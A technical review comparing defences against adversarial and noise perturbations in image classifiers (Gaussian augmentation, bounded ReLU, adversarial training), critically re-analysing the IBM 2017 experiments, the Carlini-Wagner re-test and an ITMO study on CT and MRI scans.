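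However, the search did not always find that minimum. Noise that can adapt to each image should do at least as much harm as noise that cannot, but in the tests the network kept 84.2% of its correct labels with adaptive noise and 73.3% with non-adaptive noise. The result is therefore an upper limit, like accuracy under attack.

An average probabilistic robustness of 99% across images could mean that every scan has a 1% risk of error, or that 1% of scans always fail. To distinguish these cases, *PRBench* also reports the share of images whose probabilistic robustness exceeds a threshold, such as 99%.

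### From errors in noise to the nearest error

A network that rarely misclassifies noisy copies of an image can still have an adversarial example very close to that image. Ford and colleagues show this for a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat.

Suppose the boundary lies at an L2 distance d from an image, and every point beyond it is an error. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in all directions at once, but only the movement at right angles to the boundary affects the label. That movement is a single normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The label is wrong when it exceeds d, so the error rate μ is:

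μ = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Φ gives the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value. Solving for d gives:

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

With an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at a distance of 0.23.

Noise moves an image further when the image has more pixels, although the number of pixels does not appear in this formula. The typical distance is σ × √n for n values. With σ = 0.1 in three dimensions, this is 0.17, which is less than the distance of 0.23 to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original. The network labels 99% of these copies correctly, yet an error exists 24 times closer to the original, at 0.23. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values, a change of 0.23 alters each by about 0.004, or roughly one level in an 8-bit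 image.

Reducing the error rate moves the boundary away only slowly:

| Error rate in noise, σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 |

Reducing the error rate from one in 100 noisy copies to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. A test with a few hundred noisy scans cannot distinguish the last three rows, and even in the last row, the nearest error is far closer to the original scan than a typical noisy copy is.

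Real networks have curved boundaries, so the formula gives only an estimate, although Ford and colleagues found that it was close for most trained networks. The formula can also convert error counts on noisy CT and MRI scans into rough distances to the boundary.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, an attacker who starts from a noisy copy has at least a 50% chance of being within 0.23 of an error.

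### Brier score

The Brier score measures whether a network's probabilities are trustworthy. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues define it as:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of disease, and yᵢ is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. A lower score is better. If a patient has a tumour, a prediction of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a prediction of 60% adds 0.16, although both give the correct label with a cut-off of 50%. A confident mistake, such as a prediction of 10%, adds 0.81.

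Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured the Brier score on unaltered images and on images with altered contrast, an example of distribution shift. On chest X-rays, adversarial training gave the highest accuracy under strong attacks, but its Brier score was sensitive to the change in contrast. Testing only with attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

The score depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 1% of patients have it, a program that predicts 1% for everyone gets a score of 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the program cannot tell one patient from another.

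### Visibility

The simplest stand-in for a person's judgement of how visible a change is would be the L2 distance. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same information in decibels. For n pixel values between 0 and 1, it is:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(√n / ‖δ‖₂)

If every pixel of a 512-by-512 scan changes by 0.01, the L2 distance is 5.12 and the PSNR is 40 decibels. Turning a black 5-by-5-pixel patch white gives almost the same values, 5 and 40.2 decibels. A radiologist might overlook the first change but could mistake the second for a calcification. For images of the same size, PSNR gives no information beyond the L2 distance, which explains why Curl and colleagues found a perfect inverse rank correlation between them.

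The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns, to which human vision is sensitive. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) combines SSIM with visual checks by the first authors, who compared some original and attacked images side by side. As a control, the study also shuffles the attack's pixel changes at random, which keeps the size of the change the same in every norm but destroys its pattern. If accuracy falls only with the unshuffled version, the pattern caused the drop.

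Tests with people are more convincing, but they can measure different things. In a blinded test by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, observers began to notice attacks on a convolutional network at an ε of 0.19. An ε more than 100 times smaller, 0.0015, was enough to lower the network's AUC for kidney cancer types from 0.960 to 0.429. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021) describes a test of diagnosis instead of detection. A pathologist who did not know the original labels assessed 20 tumour images and their attacked versions. The researchers compared how many tumours the pathologist recognised in each set, which checks the assumption that an attack does not change the correct label.

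Detection rates also need to be reported with false-alarm rates, because someone who called every image fake would detect every attack. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, five breast radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered mammograms. When they assessed 100 genuine mammograms without knowing that all were genuine, two recognised about 90% of them as real, but the other three recognised far fewer.

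### What a comparison of defences should report

No single measure covers both attacks and scanner noise, so a comparison should report several for each defended network and for an undefended one:

- clean accuracy for each class, along with the AUC;
- accuracy under a strong white-box attack, computed afresh for each network, at several budgets with the norm and pixel scale stated;
- accuracy under realistic noise and other scanner changes, with their type and strength;
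- the Brier score on ordinary and shifted images;
- clinicians' judgement of whether the largest changes are visible or alter the diagnosis.

Every percentage should be calculated on the same images, or be reported with a note of which images are excluded. Otherwise a defence that lowers clean accuracy can seem more robust, because the difficult images are no longer counted.

Noise tests do not rely on gradients, so they can also help check the results of a gradient-based attack. Ford and colleagues found that several defences that had only masked their gradients did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise. File format also affects the results. One of their networks classified 57% of very noisy photographs correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression.

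Mouton and colleagues come closer to this standard than most medical studies. They report balanced accuracy, test with AutoAttack at 4/255, and measure performance on images with noise, blur, altered contrast and compression. But they average the results over these changes, so a gain on noise could hide a loss on contrast.

A comparison needs enough patients and repeated training runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 200 independent test images and 60% accuracy under attack, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, before allowing for differences between training runs.

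## The first comparison, on digits and small photographs

*Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, by Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat of IBM Research, proposed Gaussian data augmentation and bounded ReLU as defences and compared them with adversarial training. They found that training on Gaussian noise protected a network much better than adversarial training did. The later comparison on CT and MRI scans ranked the two in the opposite order. The team presented its results at a security workshop on 3 November 2017. That same month, Carlini and Wagner published a re-test in which a stronger attack defeated both proposed defences.

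### The IBM experiment

Zantedeschi and colleagues used two standard collections of small images. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 and 10,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. On the digits, they started from a plain network with three convolutional layers and ReLU, and trained these defended versions of it:

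- adversarial training with FGSM and a budget of 0.3;
- Gaussian augmentation with ten noisy copies of each image and a sigma of 0.3 (0.05 for the photographs);
- the same augmentation together with bounded ReLU, with a cut-off of 1.

Bounded ReLU without noise appeared only in their separate test of network architectures, so the main comparison does not rank it on its own.

The two kinds of altered digit were about equally far from the originals. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 shifts each of the 784 pixels by 0.3, which gives an L2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. Noise with a sigma of 0.3 moves a digit by about the same distance, if pixel values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The two changes differed in direction, since FGSM computes the direction and noise is random.

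They also tested virtual adversarial training, a relative of adversarial training that needs no labels and works much like the second term of TRADES.

### Results on the digits

In the main white-box test, the attacker increased the strength of an FGSM attack in small steps until the network's prediction changed. Robustness is the average relative change to the input needed to do this.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Robustness |
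|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.07% | 0.202 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 56.44% | 0.226 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 73.32% | 0.308 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 73.96% | 0.440 |
| Gaussian augmentation and bounded ReLU | 69.56% | 0.471 |

Noise training more than doubled the robustness figure, while FGSM adversarial training raised it by only 12%. Adding the cap raised the figure a little further but lowered accuracy by 4 points. Virtual adversarial training was nearly as accurate as noise training, which suggests that the poor result for adversarial training was due more to FGSM than to the general idea.

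Zantedeschi and colleagues instead blamed adversarial training for covering only a few directions, and argued that it leaves the loss steeper in the others. They also pointed out that some earlier work had reported better results because it computed the attack on the undefended network. They used the stricter test of computing it on the defended network.

### A search that failed on half the images

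An attack that grows until the label changes should leave accuracy close to zero, but the undefended network still classified 52% of the digits correctly, so there is reason to be cautious about the accuracy figures.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, which describes software the same team helped write, explains how this can happen. The program tries FGSM with a perturbation of one step, then two, three and so on, up to a preset maximum. If the label still has not changed, the program records a failure. Every attempt follows the same direction, so the search misses adversarial examples in other directions. The accuracy figures are therefore roughly the share of digits on which this search failed, and some of those digits may still have had adversarial examples within the preset maximum.

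The robustness figures have a related problem, because the toolbox averages the size of the change only over successful attacks. If the 2017 experiment did the same, 0.202 is an average over about 48% of the digits, and 0.440 over only about 26%.

Suppose the search fools the classifier on five digits out of ten, with relative changes of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.22. If a defence flattens the gradients of the first three digits so that the search fails on them, the average over the remaining two is 0.4, although no decision boundary has moved.

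### Attacks carried over from another network

Zantedeschi and colleagues also ran black-box tests, in which they computed adversarial examples on an undefended residual network and tested the other networks on them. The attacks included Carlini-Wagner, which they called the "strongest to date" in a talk that November, *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017). They used it only in these black-box tests, never directly on a defended network.

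| Images and attack | Ordinary | FGSM adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation | Gaussian and bounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FGSM | 94.46% | 91.86% | 98.47% | 98.08% |
| Digits, Carlini-Wagner | 93.10% | 97.71% | 97.87% | 98.03% |
| Photographs, FGSM | 51.55% | 51.94% | 59.96% | 55.65% |
| Photographs, Carlini-Wagner | 77.79% | 71.02% | 76.61% | 74.78% |

On digits altered by FGSM, the adversarially trained network did worse than the undefended one, even though it had trained on FGSM examples with three times the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues had substantially reduced errors on FGSM examples with the same kind of training, so IBM's version seems to have been weak even for a one-step method. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, it trailed the noise-trained network by a smaller margin, 0.16 points, or 16 digits in 10,000.

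The results on the photographs give less support to noise training. The undefended network beat both noise-trained versions on three of the five attacks, including the Carlini-Wagner attack. Those three attacks make changes just large enough to fool the network they target, and such changes often fail on another network. The last row of the table is therefore probably close to each network's clean accuracy. If so, clean accuracy fell by about 1 point with noise training, 3 points with noise and the cap, and 7 points with FGSM adversarial training.

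Adding the cap to noise training lowered accuracy under all five attacks on photographs and under three of the five on digits. The IBM results therefore gave little reason to combine them, apart from the slightly higher robustness figure in the white-box test.

Noise training was not always the best defence on digits either. When the attacker added a random step before FGSM, the classifier got 80.25% of the digits right with noise training and 91.09% with feature squeezing, which here rounded each pixel to black or white. A ranking on MNIST can depend on peculiarities of the digits. Rounding suits them because they are almost entirely black and white already, but it would destroy most of the information in a CT or MRI scan.

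### The re-test

Carlini and Wagner applied their own L2 attack, without modification, to the first 1,000 test images of each collection. For every image, they picked one of the wrong labels at random and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. The attack succeeded on every image, whichever defence the network had. The useful measure was therefore the average L2 distance that the attack needed:

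| Network | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Noise training increased the distance by 30% on digits and 18% on photographs. Bounded ReLU made little difference, either alone or combined with noise training.

These gains are too small to matter much in practice. Spread evenly over a photograph, the change that fooled the network amounts to 2.6 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value without the defences and 3.1 with both. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for the defended network no easier to see than those for an undefended one, although Zantedeschi and colleagues had argued that their defences would force an attacker to make visible changes.

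Differences between undefended networks were larger than the gain from the defences. Carlini and Wagner tested two other defences in the same paper and compared each with its own undefended network. The average distance for undefended CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, while noise training added 0.10.

The re-test also suggests how far FGSM had overestimated robustness. A typical MNIST digit has an L2 norm of about 9, so IBM's figure of 0.440 for noise training corresponds to a change of about 4. Carlini and Wagner needed only 2.66 on average, even though they were aiming for one particular wrong label, which takes at least as large a change as reaching any wrong label. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different networks and may have averaged over different digits.

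After training on noisy copies of images, the classifiers still misclassified inputs much closer to the originals than those copies were. A noisy digit was about 8.4 from its original, and the attack found an error at about a third of that distance. A noisy photograph was 2.8 from its original, and the attack found an error at 0.66, about a quarter of that distance.

Carlini and Wagner could not obtain IBM's code, so they rebuilt the defence from the paper. They describe drawing fresh noise for each training image, whereas Zantedeschi and colleagues trained on the originals together with ten noisy copies of each. A faithful copy might have given somewhat different distances, but it seems unlikely to have withstood the attack, because the rebuilt versions failed on all 1,000 images in both collections.

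### Evidence on stronger adversarial training

The re-test did not include adversarial training. Carlini and Wagner state that it increases the change needed to fool a classifier by a "significantly larger amount" than IBM's defences do, but they cite Mądry and colleagues for this.

Mądry and colleagues had published their PGD version of adversarial training in June 2017. Their best digit network classified more than 89% of the test images correctly under the strongest white-box attacks they tried. Zantedeschi and colleagues cited that paper but did not test its method.

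In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested whether adversarial training increases the distance to the nearest adversarial example or only makes such examples harder for current attacks to find. They started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack. A program called Reluplex then either proved that no closer one existed within a given distance or produced one. They repeated this search, narrowing the range each time, until they knew the distance to the nearest adversarial example to within 0.001.

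This method is so slow that they had to use a digit network with only 24 neurons in each hidden layer. They tried 90 combinations of image and wrong label, and the program finished for both the ordinary and the PGD-trained network in 35 of them. In those cases, adversarial training increased the average L-infinity distance to the nearest error from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. That gain does not depend on which attack the researchers used, so no future attack can undo it on those images. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the nearest error closer, by 13% on average.

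The factor of 4.2 is not directly comparable with the 30% for noise training, because the two use different norms. Mądry and colleagues' method trains against L-infinity changes, and its advantage can be much smaller in another norm. When Carlini and colleagues measured L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the average distance over all 90 combinations rose by only about 8%. That figure is uncertain, because Reluplex finished only 6 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network.

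*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) also provides some evidence in the L2 norm. In its examples of digits altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, fooling an adversarially trained network took much larger changes than fooling an ordinary one, and some of the altered digits looked like a different digit. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the changes typically remained hard to see even with adversarial training.

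Adversarial training also held up when other researchers tried to break it. In slides from a talk about defeating published defences, Carlini (2018) lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence as one that he and his colleague could not break at all, meaning that they could not show it was weaker than its inventors had reported. Mądry and colleagues had themselves reported that PGD fooled their network on more than half of the photographs.

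### Why noise training won the first comparison

IBM's adversarial training was weak in two ways. It used FGSM with a large budget, a combination prone to label leaking. It also seems to have computed the adversarial examples only once, against the undefended network. Zantedeschi and colleagues summarised the procedure in their talk as "train + attack + retrain", and their paper lists having to train the model twice as a drawback.

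The attack used to judge the defences was also weak. Even without a defence, FGSM failed to find existing errors on about half of the digits, so a defence could score well just by making FGSM fail more often. Under the stronger attack, noise training lost most of its apparent benefit and bounded ReLU lost nearly all of its own. These results and those for PGD training reverse IBM's ranking of the defences against computed attacks, although neither 2017 paper tested all three under the same strong attack.

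On medical images, Vatian and colleagues ranked adversarial training first, Gaussian augmentation second and bounded ReLU third. Stronger adversarial training cannot explain this reversal, because theirs also relied on simple attacks, FGSM and JSMA. They judged the defences by errors on images with random Gaussian noise, which should have favoured the network trained on such noise.

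## The three-way comparison on CT and MRI scans

At a conference in Moscow in April 2019, Vatian and colleagues from ITMO University in St Petersburg presented what still appears to be the only comparison of all three defences on medical images. They took the defences from the IBM paper, but they wanted to know whether a scanner's own noise can turn a CT or MRI scan into an adversarial example, and whether simple methods can prevent this. They therefore ranked the networks by their errors on random noise rather than by their accuracy under attack.

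### Eight networks

The CT images came from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest scans for lung cancer screening. The MRI images came from BRATS 2015, which holds brain scans of 274 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Vatian and colleagues used 8-bit images, with grey levels from 0 to 255.

The classifier is adapted from a network that another team designed to judge whether lung nodules are malignant. It combines a U-Net with a region proposal network. The U-Net shrinks the image in stages, so that deeper layers take in larger areas, and then enlarges it, using shortcuts to restore the fine detail lost in shrinking. The region proposal network marks the parts of a scan most likely to contain something of interest. The combined network has 17 convolutional layers with ReLU, one more convolution and a softmax over two classes.

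The paper does not name the two classes. For CT they may be "nodule" and "no nodule", or "malignant" and "benign". The MRI classes are harder to guess, because every patient in BRATS has a tumour.

For each collection, Vatian and colleagues trained the network in four ways:

- on the original images, with ReLU;
- on the original images and copies with Gaussian noise;
- on the original images and adversarial examples made with FGSM and JSMA;
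- on the original images, with bounded ReLU in place of ReLU.

Unlike the main IBM comparison, this design tests bounded ReLU on its own. But the paper leaves out the cut-off t, the budgets of the two attacks and the number of altered images. Its description suggests the team computed the adversarial examples once and added them to the training set, which is the weaker form of adversarial training.

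The paper lists one training schedule of 32 epochs with a batch size of 128. If all the networks used it, those trained with added images also received more weight updates. One noisy copy per image would double the updates, and one adversarial example per image from each attack would triple them. Some of the benefit credited to noise or attacks could therefore come from longer training, which the bounded ReLU network did not get.

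### The test and its results

The test had five steps:

1. Train a network on the CT or MRI images.
2. Pick one image from the same dataset that the network classifies correctly with a probability of 0.72, and make 10,000 copies of it, each with fresh Gaussian noise.
3. Classify the copies.
4. Count the copies for which the probability of the correct class falls below 0.5.
5. Measure the L2 distance between the original image and these misclassified copies.

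The fourth step produced the ranking:

| Training | CT errors per 10,000 | MRI errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 285 |
| Bounded ReLU | 60 | 68 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 21 | 26 |
| Adversarial training | 12 | 15 |

Adversarial training cut the errors by a factor of 17 on CT and 19 on MRI. Gaussian augmentation cut them by a factor of about 10, and bounded ReLU by 3 to 4. Adversarial training raised the probabilistic robustness for the CT image from 98.0% to 99.88%.

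Vatian and colleagues concluded that scanner noise can produce adversarial examples and that adversarial training gives the best protection. However, the counts measure only the effect of random noise around one image per collection, not how any of the eight networks would perform against FGSM, PGD or any other computed attack.

### Noise far weaker than a scanner's

The added noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. On a scale of 0 to 255, that gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 × log₁₀(255/0.5), or about 54 decibels. Vatian and colleagues state that this noise matches the working range of CT and MRI, but 54 decibels is above the ranges they give, which are 30 to 40 for ordinary CT and 20 to 50 for MRI. Noise in that CT range has a standard deviation of 2.6 to 8.1 grey levels, 5 to 16 times what they added.

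Such weak noise hardly alters an 8-bit image. After rounding to whole grey levels, about a third of the pixels change by one level and nearly all the others stay the same. The original scan already contains noise. If its signal-to-noise ratio is 35 decibels, that noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5 levels, and the noise added in the test raised this by less than 1%.

The strength of the noise matters for the size of the differences between the defences. The linear formula that converts an error rate into a distance to the nearest error gives the following values, none of which appear in the paper. The last column extends the same calculation to noise of 40 decibels, the quiet end of the CT range:

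| Training | Distance, CT | Distance, MRI | Expected CT errors at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 σ | 1.90 σ | 34% |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.51 σ | 2.47 σ | 31% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 2.86 σ | 2.79 σ | 29% |
| Adversarial training | 3.04 σ | 2.97 σ | 28% |

So when CT errors fall 17-fold, the nearest error is only about 1.5 times as far away. The distance is 6% greater with adversarial training than with Gaussian augmentation. If the noise were five times stronger, the same distances would give error rates of 34% for the undefended network and 28% for the adversarially trained one, which is no longer an impressive difference. The last column is a rough extrapolation because real decision boundaries curve, but it shows that the large ratios in the results depend on how little noise the test used.

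The formula also gives reason to doubt the stated noise level. A distance of 2.05 σ is an L2 distance of about one grey level over the whole image. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distance of 0.56 to fool an undefended network on small photographs, which is 143 grey levels on the same scale. The scan that Vatian and colleagues chose was close to the decision boundary, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of 140. They may have added the noise on another scale, such as after rescaling the images for the network, in which case the noise was stronger than 54 decibels implies.

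They defended their choice of Gaussian noise by arguing that if errors appear with this simple noise, they are even more likely with the complex noise of real scanners. This is a reasonable argument that such errors exist, but it doesn't establish how the defences rank, because the ranking could change with CT streaks or the upward bias of MRI noise.

### Two distances and three radiologists

Vatian and colleagues published two noisy copies of the CT image to show that the errors would escape notice. The network gave the correct class a probability of 0.68 for one copy and 0.45 for the other, so only the second counted as an error. Both copies were an L2 distance of 1.89 from the original. Three practising radiologists helped to assess how similar the images looked, and Vatian and colleagues reported that the two copies were visually identical.

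The two distances are similar because noisy copies with the same sigma all lie about equally far from the original. The two copies differ in the direction of the change.

The figure of 1.89 is harder to reconcile with the stated noise. For a 512-by-512 slice, noise with a sigma of 0.5 gives an L2 distance of 256 on a scale of 0 to 255, or 1.0 on a scale of 0 to 1. A distance of 1.89 on the 0-to-1 scale would fit an image of about 930,000 values, such as a block of 98 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side. This is possible because the network's filters span three dimensions, but the paper does not give the input size.

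Vatian and colleagues show a different misclassified image for the adversarially trained network, at a distance of 4.72. They write that after adversarial training an error "requires a significantly higher level of noise", and that a doctor would easily recognise such an image and set it aside. They repeat this in their conclusion as a main benefit of the defence.

The comparison does not support that claim. According to its caption, the image at 4.72 is an FGSM image, while the image at 1.89 has random noise. The 4.72 image could not have come from the noise test, because reaching 4.72 would take 2.5 times the sigma. A proper comparison would compare the FGSM change that fools the adversarially trained network with the one that fools the undefended network, but the paper omits the second number. It also leaves out whether 4.72 was the smallest FGSM change that worked or just the result of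 the team's chosen budget.

The error counts contradict the claim more directly. Adversarial training made errors rarer in this test, but the network still misclassified 12 of the 10,000 noisy CT copies. If those copies had the same noise as the rest, they were as hard to tell from the original as the ones the radiologists saw.

The evidence from the radiologists is also thin. The paper does not report how many images they saw, whether they knew which ones had been altered, or how often they agreed.

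### One borderline image

The network gave the chosen image a probability of only 0.72, which made errors much more frequent than they would be for most scans. With two classes, the label depends on the difference between the two logits, which is ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94 for this image. An error rate of 2% means that 0.94 is 2.05 standard deviations of the shift caused by the noise, so one standard deviation is 0.46. For an image with a probability of 0.90, the difference is 2.2, and the same noise would cause about one error in a million copies. At 0.99, it would cause practically none. The 200 errors in 10,000 copies therefore do not estimate how often noise would cause errors across a hospital's patients.

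A more serious problem with the ranking is that the networks may not all have started at a probability of 0.72. If Vatian and colleagues used the undefended network to choose the image and then reused that image for the others, the defended networks may have started higher. By the same arithmetic, starting probabilities of 0.76 with bounded ReLU, 0.79 with Gaussian augmentation and 0.80 with adversarial training would reproduce all the CT counts, even if the defences did nothing to reduce sensitivity to noise. Retraining a network can easily move the probability for a borderline image by that much, in either direction.

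The procedure could also mean that they chose a new image for each network so that every test started at 0.72. That would remove the difference in confidence, but each network would have been tested on a different scan. Testing several hundred images and reporting the starting probability for each would have avoided both problems.

The test image also came from the networks' training dataset, and the paper mentions no separate test set. This probably gave Gaussian augmentation an advantage, since its training set should have included noisy copies of that image. A new patient's scan would be a harder and more relevant test for all eight networks.

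The paper also does not report clean accuracy for any network. A network that gave every image the same label would make no errors in this test if that label was correct for the chosen image. More plausibly, a defence might make a network somewhat more likely to label scans as cancer. Scans with cancer would then move away from the decision boundary and withstand more noise, while healthy scans would move towards it. The test would show the improvement but not the extra false alarms.

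### Chance in the noise and in the training

The paper contains no significance tests, but its error counts are enough to run some. Assuming the counts are independent, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.16 for 12 errors against 21, and 0.12 for 15 against 26. Neither collection alone shows a clear difference between adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation. Pooling them gives 27 errors against 47 and a p-value of about 0.03, which is modest evidence that adversarial training did better on these two images.

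The counts may not be independent. The paper refers to two noisy datasets, one for each kind of scan, which suggests that all four networks classified the same copies. If so, the p-value depends on how many errors the networks shared. If the 21 copies that the noise-trained CT network misclassified included all 12 that the adversarially trained one misclassified, the p-value would be 0.004. Vatian and colleagues do not report the overlap.

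Bounded ReLU's rank is much clearer, between Gaussian augmentation and no defence. It made 60 and 68 errors on the two collections, compared with 21 and 26 for Gaussian augmentation and 200 and 285 for the undefended networks. The gap between bounded ReLU and Gaussian augmentation is far larger than chance in the noise can explain (p < 0.0001 for each collection).

These tests account only for the random noise added to the copies. Training is also random, because the network starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. With only one network trained per method, the comparison can't separate the effect of a defence from chance differences between training runs.

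Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, measured how large that luck can be. They trained a small convolutional network to label each CT slice as head and neck, chest, abdomen or leg. To obtain real scanner noise, they scanned a life-size model of a human body 150 times at each of four positions, using a normal X-ray exposure. They then repeated the scans at an eighth of that exposure, which makes the noise almost three times as strong.

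At the low exposure, their first network mislabelled 86 of the 150 chest scans (57.3%) as abdomen but made no errors on the abdomen scans. They then repeated the training 100 times with the same images and settings. All the resulting networks did well on ordinary test images, with average scores of about 99%. At the low exposure, 86 of the 100 networks were stable, and the average error rate on the chest scans was 1.2%. The first network had been the most accurate of ten candidates on ordinary images, yet it was far less robust to noise than the average retrained network.

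Classifying body regions is much easier than classifying lung nodules, so these rates may not apply to other networks. But if each ITMO network had a 14% chance of being unstable, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of the four CT networks was unstable too. An unstable undefended network would make every defence look good, and an unstable noise-trained network could have put adversarial training first.

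The three defences ranked in the same order on CT and MRI, which is reassuring but weak support for that ranking. Chance alone would produce this agreement one time in six, and any flaw in the procedure that favoured one defence on CT would probably have favoured it on MRI as well.

### Noise training on its own ground

The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. In this test, all three defences reduced errors from weak Gaussian noise added to a borderline scan, and bounded ReLU clearly reduced them least. Adversarial training did as well as Gaussian augmentation or somewhat better. This is still surprising, because the test used the kind of noise the augmented network had trained on.

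One possible reason is that the training noise was very weak. The paper gives a single sigma for all its experiments. If the team also used it for augmentation, the training sigma was about 25 times smaller than the 0.05 that Zantedeschi and colleagues chose for photographs. Stronger training noise might have changed the ranking.

Training on noise does not always help much, even against the same noise. *No Surprises* (2020) tested networks that search CT scans for lung nodules. It simulated CT scanner noise by drawing each value from a Poisson distribution. On patches with real nodules, networks trained with Poisson noise were not much more robust to it than the baseline. They did better on patches of pure noise, which a good detector should ignore. They were also more robust than the baseline to adversarial noise on patches without nodules.

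Peng and colleagues got better results from noise training, though they used a selective version of it. They simulated CT noise by filtering independent Gaussian noise so that neighbouring pixels varied together, as they do in real scans, and the pattern differed in each part of the image. The simulation predicted an error rate of 59.6% for the low-exposure chest scans, close to the 57.3% they had measured. They then retrained the network on an expanded training set, adding only the noisy images that had changed its label. The error rate on the real chest scans fell from 57.3% to 15.3% after one round, and after two rounds there were no errors at any of the four positions.

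This procedure uses random noise, as Gaussian augmentation does, but keeps only the examples that cause errors, much as adversarial training concentrates on harmful changes. Its success suggests that noise training can work well against scanner noise when the noise is realistic and the training concentrates on mistakes. Peng and colleagues tested it on the same artificial body that had supplied part of the training data, so it may work less well on new patients. They did not compare it with adversarial training or ordinary Gaussian augmentation.

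### How later papers describe the study

Papers that cite the ITMO study often present it as a test against attacks. Apostolidis and Papakostas correctly report that adversarial training was the most effective of the three defences, but their summary table lists FGSM and JSMA as the "tested attacks". Vatian and colleagues used these attacks to make training images and reported error rates only for random noise. A reader relying on the table would conclude that the defended networks had withstood two white-box attacks.

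The same table gives the benefit as an improvement of up to 2%. If this refers to the share of noisy copies classified correctly, it matches the CT result, a rise of 1.9 percentage points, but not the MRI result, a rise of 2.7 points. Readers who don't know that all the copies came from a single image could mistake the figure for a gain in diagnostic accuracy.

Dong and colleagues make the opposite mistake. Their table correctly gives Gaussian noise as the test, but their text describes the three defences as parts of one system, in which the researchers added noise to adversarially trained data and replaced ReLU with bounded ReLU. Vatian and colleagues trained a separate network for each defence and never combined them. The misreading turns a comparison into a recommendation to use all three together, for which Vatian and colleagues' study offers no evidence.

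A third description omits the defences. In *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022) write that Vatian and colleagues "created an attack" based on the natural noise of imaging systems. Two of these three researchers had written the 2021 survey, whose discussion section describes the study in much the same way. Vatian and colleagues did use the phrase "natural" adversarial attacks, which invites this reading, but their program drew the noise at random and did not search for a harmful example.

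## Later medical studies with computed attacks

Vatian and colleagues tested their networks only on random noise. Most later medical studies use attacks computed to mislead the classifier, so they show how much a defence helps against a deliberate attacker. Nearly all of them include adversarial training, which they usually compare with image alterations, other network designs or input filters, and seldom with Gaussian augmentation.

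### Seven training methods on three kinds of scan

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared seven training methods on three tasks:

- chest X-rays: 6,432 images labelled as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal, with an 18-layer ResNet;
- mammograms: 9,173 images labelled as cancer or no cancer, with a 50-layer ResNet;
- lung ultrasound: 3,119 frames from 195 videos, with the same labels and type of network as the X-rays.

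They kept a fifth of each collection for testing and trained five networks per method. For the methods that use adversarial examples, they computed these with 7 steps of PGD. The test attack used 20 steps on every network.

| Method | Images it learns to label | Predictions it also has to keep similar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Original | – |
| Adversarial training | Attacked | – |
| AdvL | Original and attacked | – |
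| DataAug | Original and contrast-altered | – |
| AugMix | Original | Original and two altered copies |
| RobustAugMix | Original | Original, altered copy and attacked copy |
| RTDA (their proposal) | Attacked | Original, altered copy and attacked copy |

AugMix makes its altered copies by chaining and blending simple operations. In this study, the copies differed from the originals in contrast, to imitate differences between machines and operators. None of the seven methods trains on Gaussian noise, so the study compares adversarial training with a different kind of augmentation than Vatian and colleagues used.

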